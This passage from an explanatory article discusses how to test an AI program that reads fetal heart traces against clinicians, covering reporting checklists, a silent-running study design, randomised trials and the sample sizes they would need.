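New signals also need to be shown to improve outcomes. Devoe recounts that American hospitals abandoned fetal pulse oximetry, which measures oxygen in the baby's blood, after a large trial found no difference in outcomes whether or not staff could see the readings. Another oximetry device, from Raydiant, has completed an early feasibility study, according to MedTech Spectrum's *GE HealthCare and Raydiant Oximetry Partner to Advance Fetal Monitoring Technology*.

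### What reporting standards ask about clinicians

Three checklists set out what researchers should disclose. STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. It keeps the older STARD checklist's requirements to report whether a threshold was fixed in advance, what clinical information the test's readers had, and what treatment patients received between the test and the outcome. Researchers who follow it must therefore disclose several of the problems with the clinicians' 31% detection rate.

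Under TRIPOD+AI (2024), which covers prediction models, researchers should report how they dealt with treatments given to patients. This is directly relevant to the treatment paradox, although disclosing the problem does not correct it. Under DECIDE-AI (2022), which covers the first use of an AI system in real care, they should report who the users were, how often they disagreed with the system and why. A record of this kind would have helped INFANT's investigators, who could not tell whether staff had acted properly on abnormalities they recognised, except in the cases that the panel reviewed.

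These standards cover only the reporting of studies, not their design. Researchers can comply by stating that they counted clinicians' detections from delivery records, but disclosing this does not make the comparison fairer.

### A fair test

A fair comparison would begin by running the program on live labours without showing staff its output. It should include every monitored birth at the chosen hospitals, with cord blood taken from every baby and later illness recorded, so that missing cases do not favour either the program or the clinicians.

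At set times, such as every 30 minutes, the midwife or doctor would enter a level of concern from one to five and whether they wanted to treat the cause or deliver the baby. The computer would store the program's score at the same moment. Staff would also record the time of each decision to operate and of any other treatment, such as stopping oxytocin. Frequent requests for ratings might make staff more watchful, so the hospital could request them in a random half of labours and compare care between the two halves.

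The program and the clinicians it is compared with need the same information. The program could receive the risk factors and progress notes that staff have, or a second group of clinicians could judge the trace alone at the same moments. These comparisons measure different things, and the first is closer to practice. Researchers should use earlier births to set the program's threshold beforehand, then report the resulting false-positive rate even if that rate misses the target.

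The most useful result of running the program silently, with its output hidden from staff, would be a count of the compromised babies it flagged while staff were unconcerned, and how long before birth it flagged them. A trial would have little benefit to detect if there were few such babies. Even with a high count, researchers would not know how many of those babies an alarm could save or how many extra operations it would cause.

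Testing whether a tool that outperforms clinicians improves births requires a randomised trial with an agreed response to each alarm, such as a senior review within ten minutes. The trial should measure deaths, brain injury and operations, and record whether staff followed the agreed response. Staff would still need to be free to depart from it when other aspects of the labour justified doing so.

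The main obstacle to a trial is the number of women it would need. In INFANT, 1.9% of babies with a cord pH result had a pH below 7.05. If alarms prevented 22% of such cases, the full gap between 53% and 31%, a trial of about 30,000 women would have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If they prevented 5%, as in the invented example at the start of this section, a trial would need about 630,000 women to have the same chance. A trial designed to detect a reduction in brain injury would need even more women for the same proportional benefit, because brain injury is much rarer.

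Randomising whole hospitals would avoid the learning problem, but women at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each woman adds less information. With 5,000 births per hospital and a correlation of only 0.0005 between outcomes at the same hospital, the required sample would rise from 30,000 women to about 105,000. Randomising individual women avoids that increase, but if learning halved the apparent benefit, the trial would need to be about four times as large.
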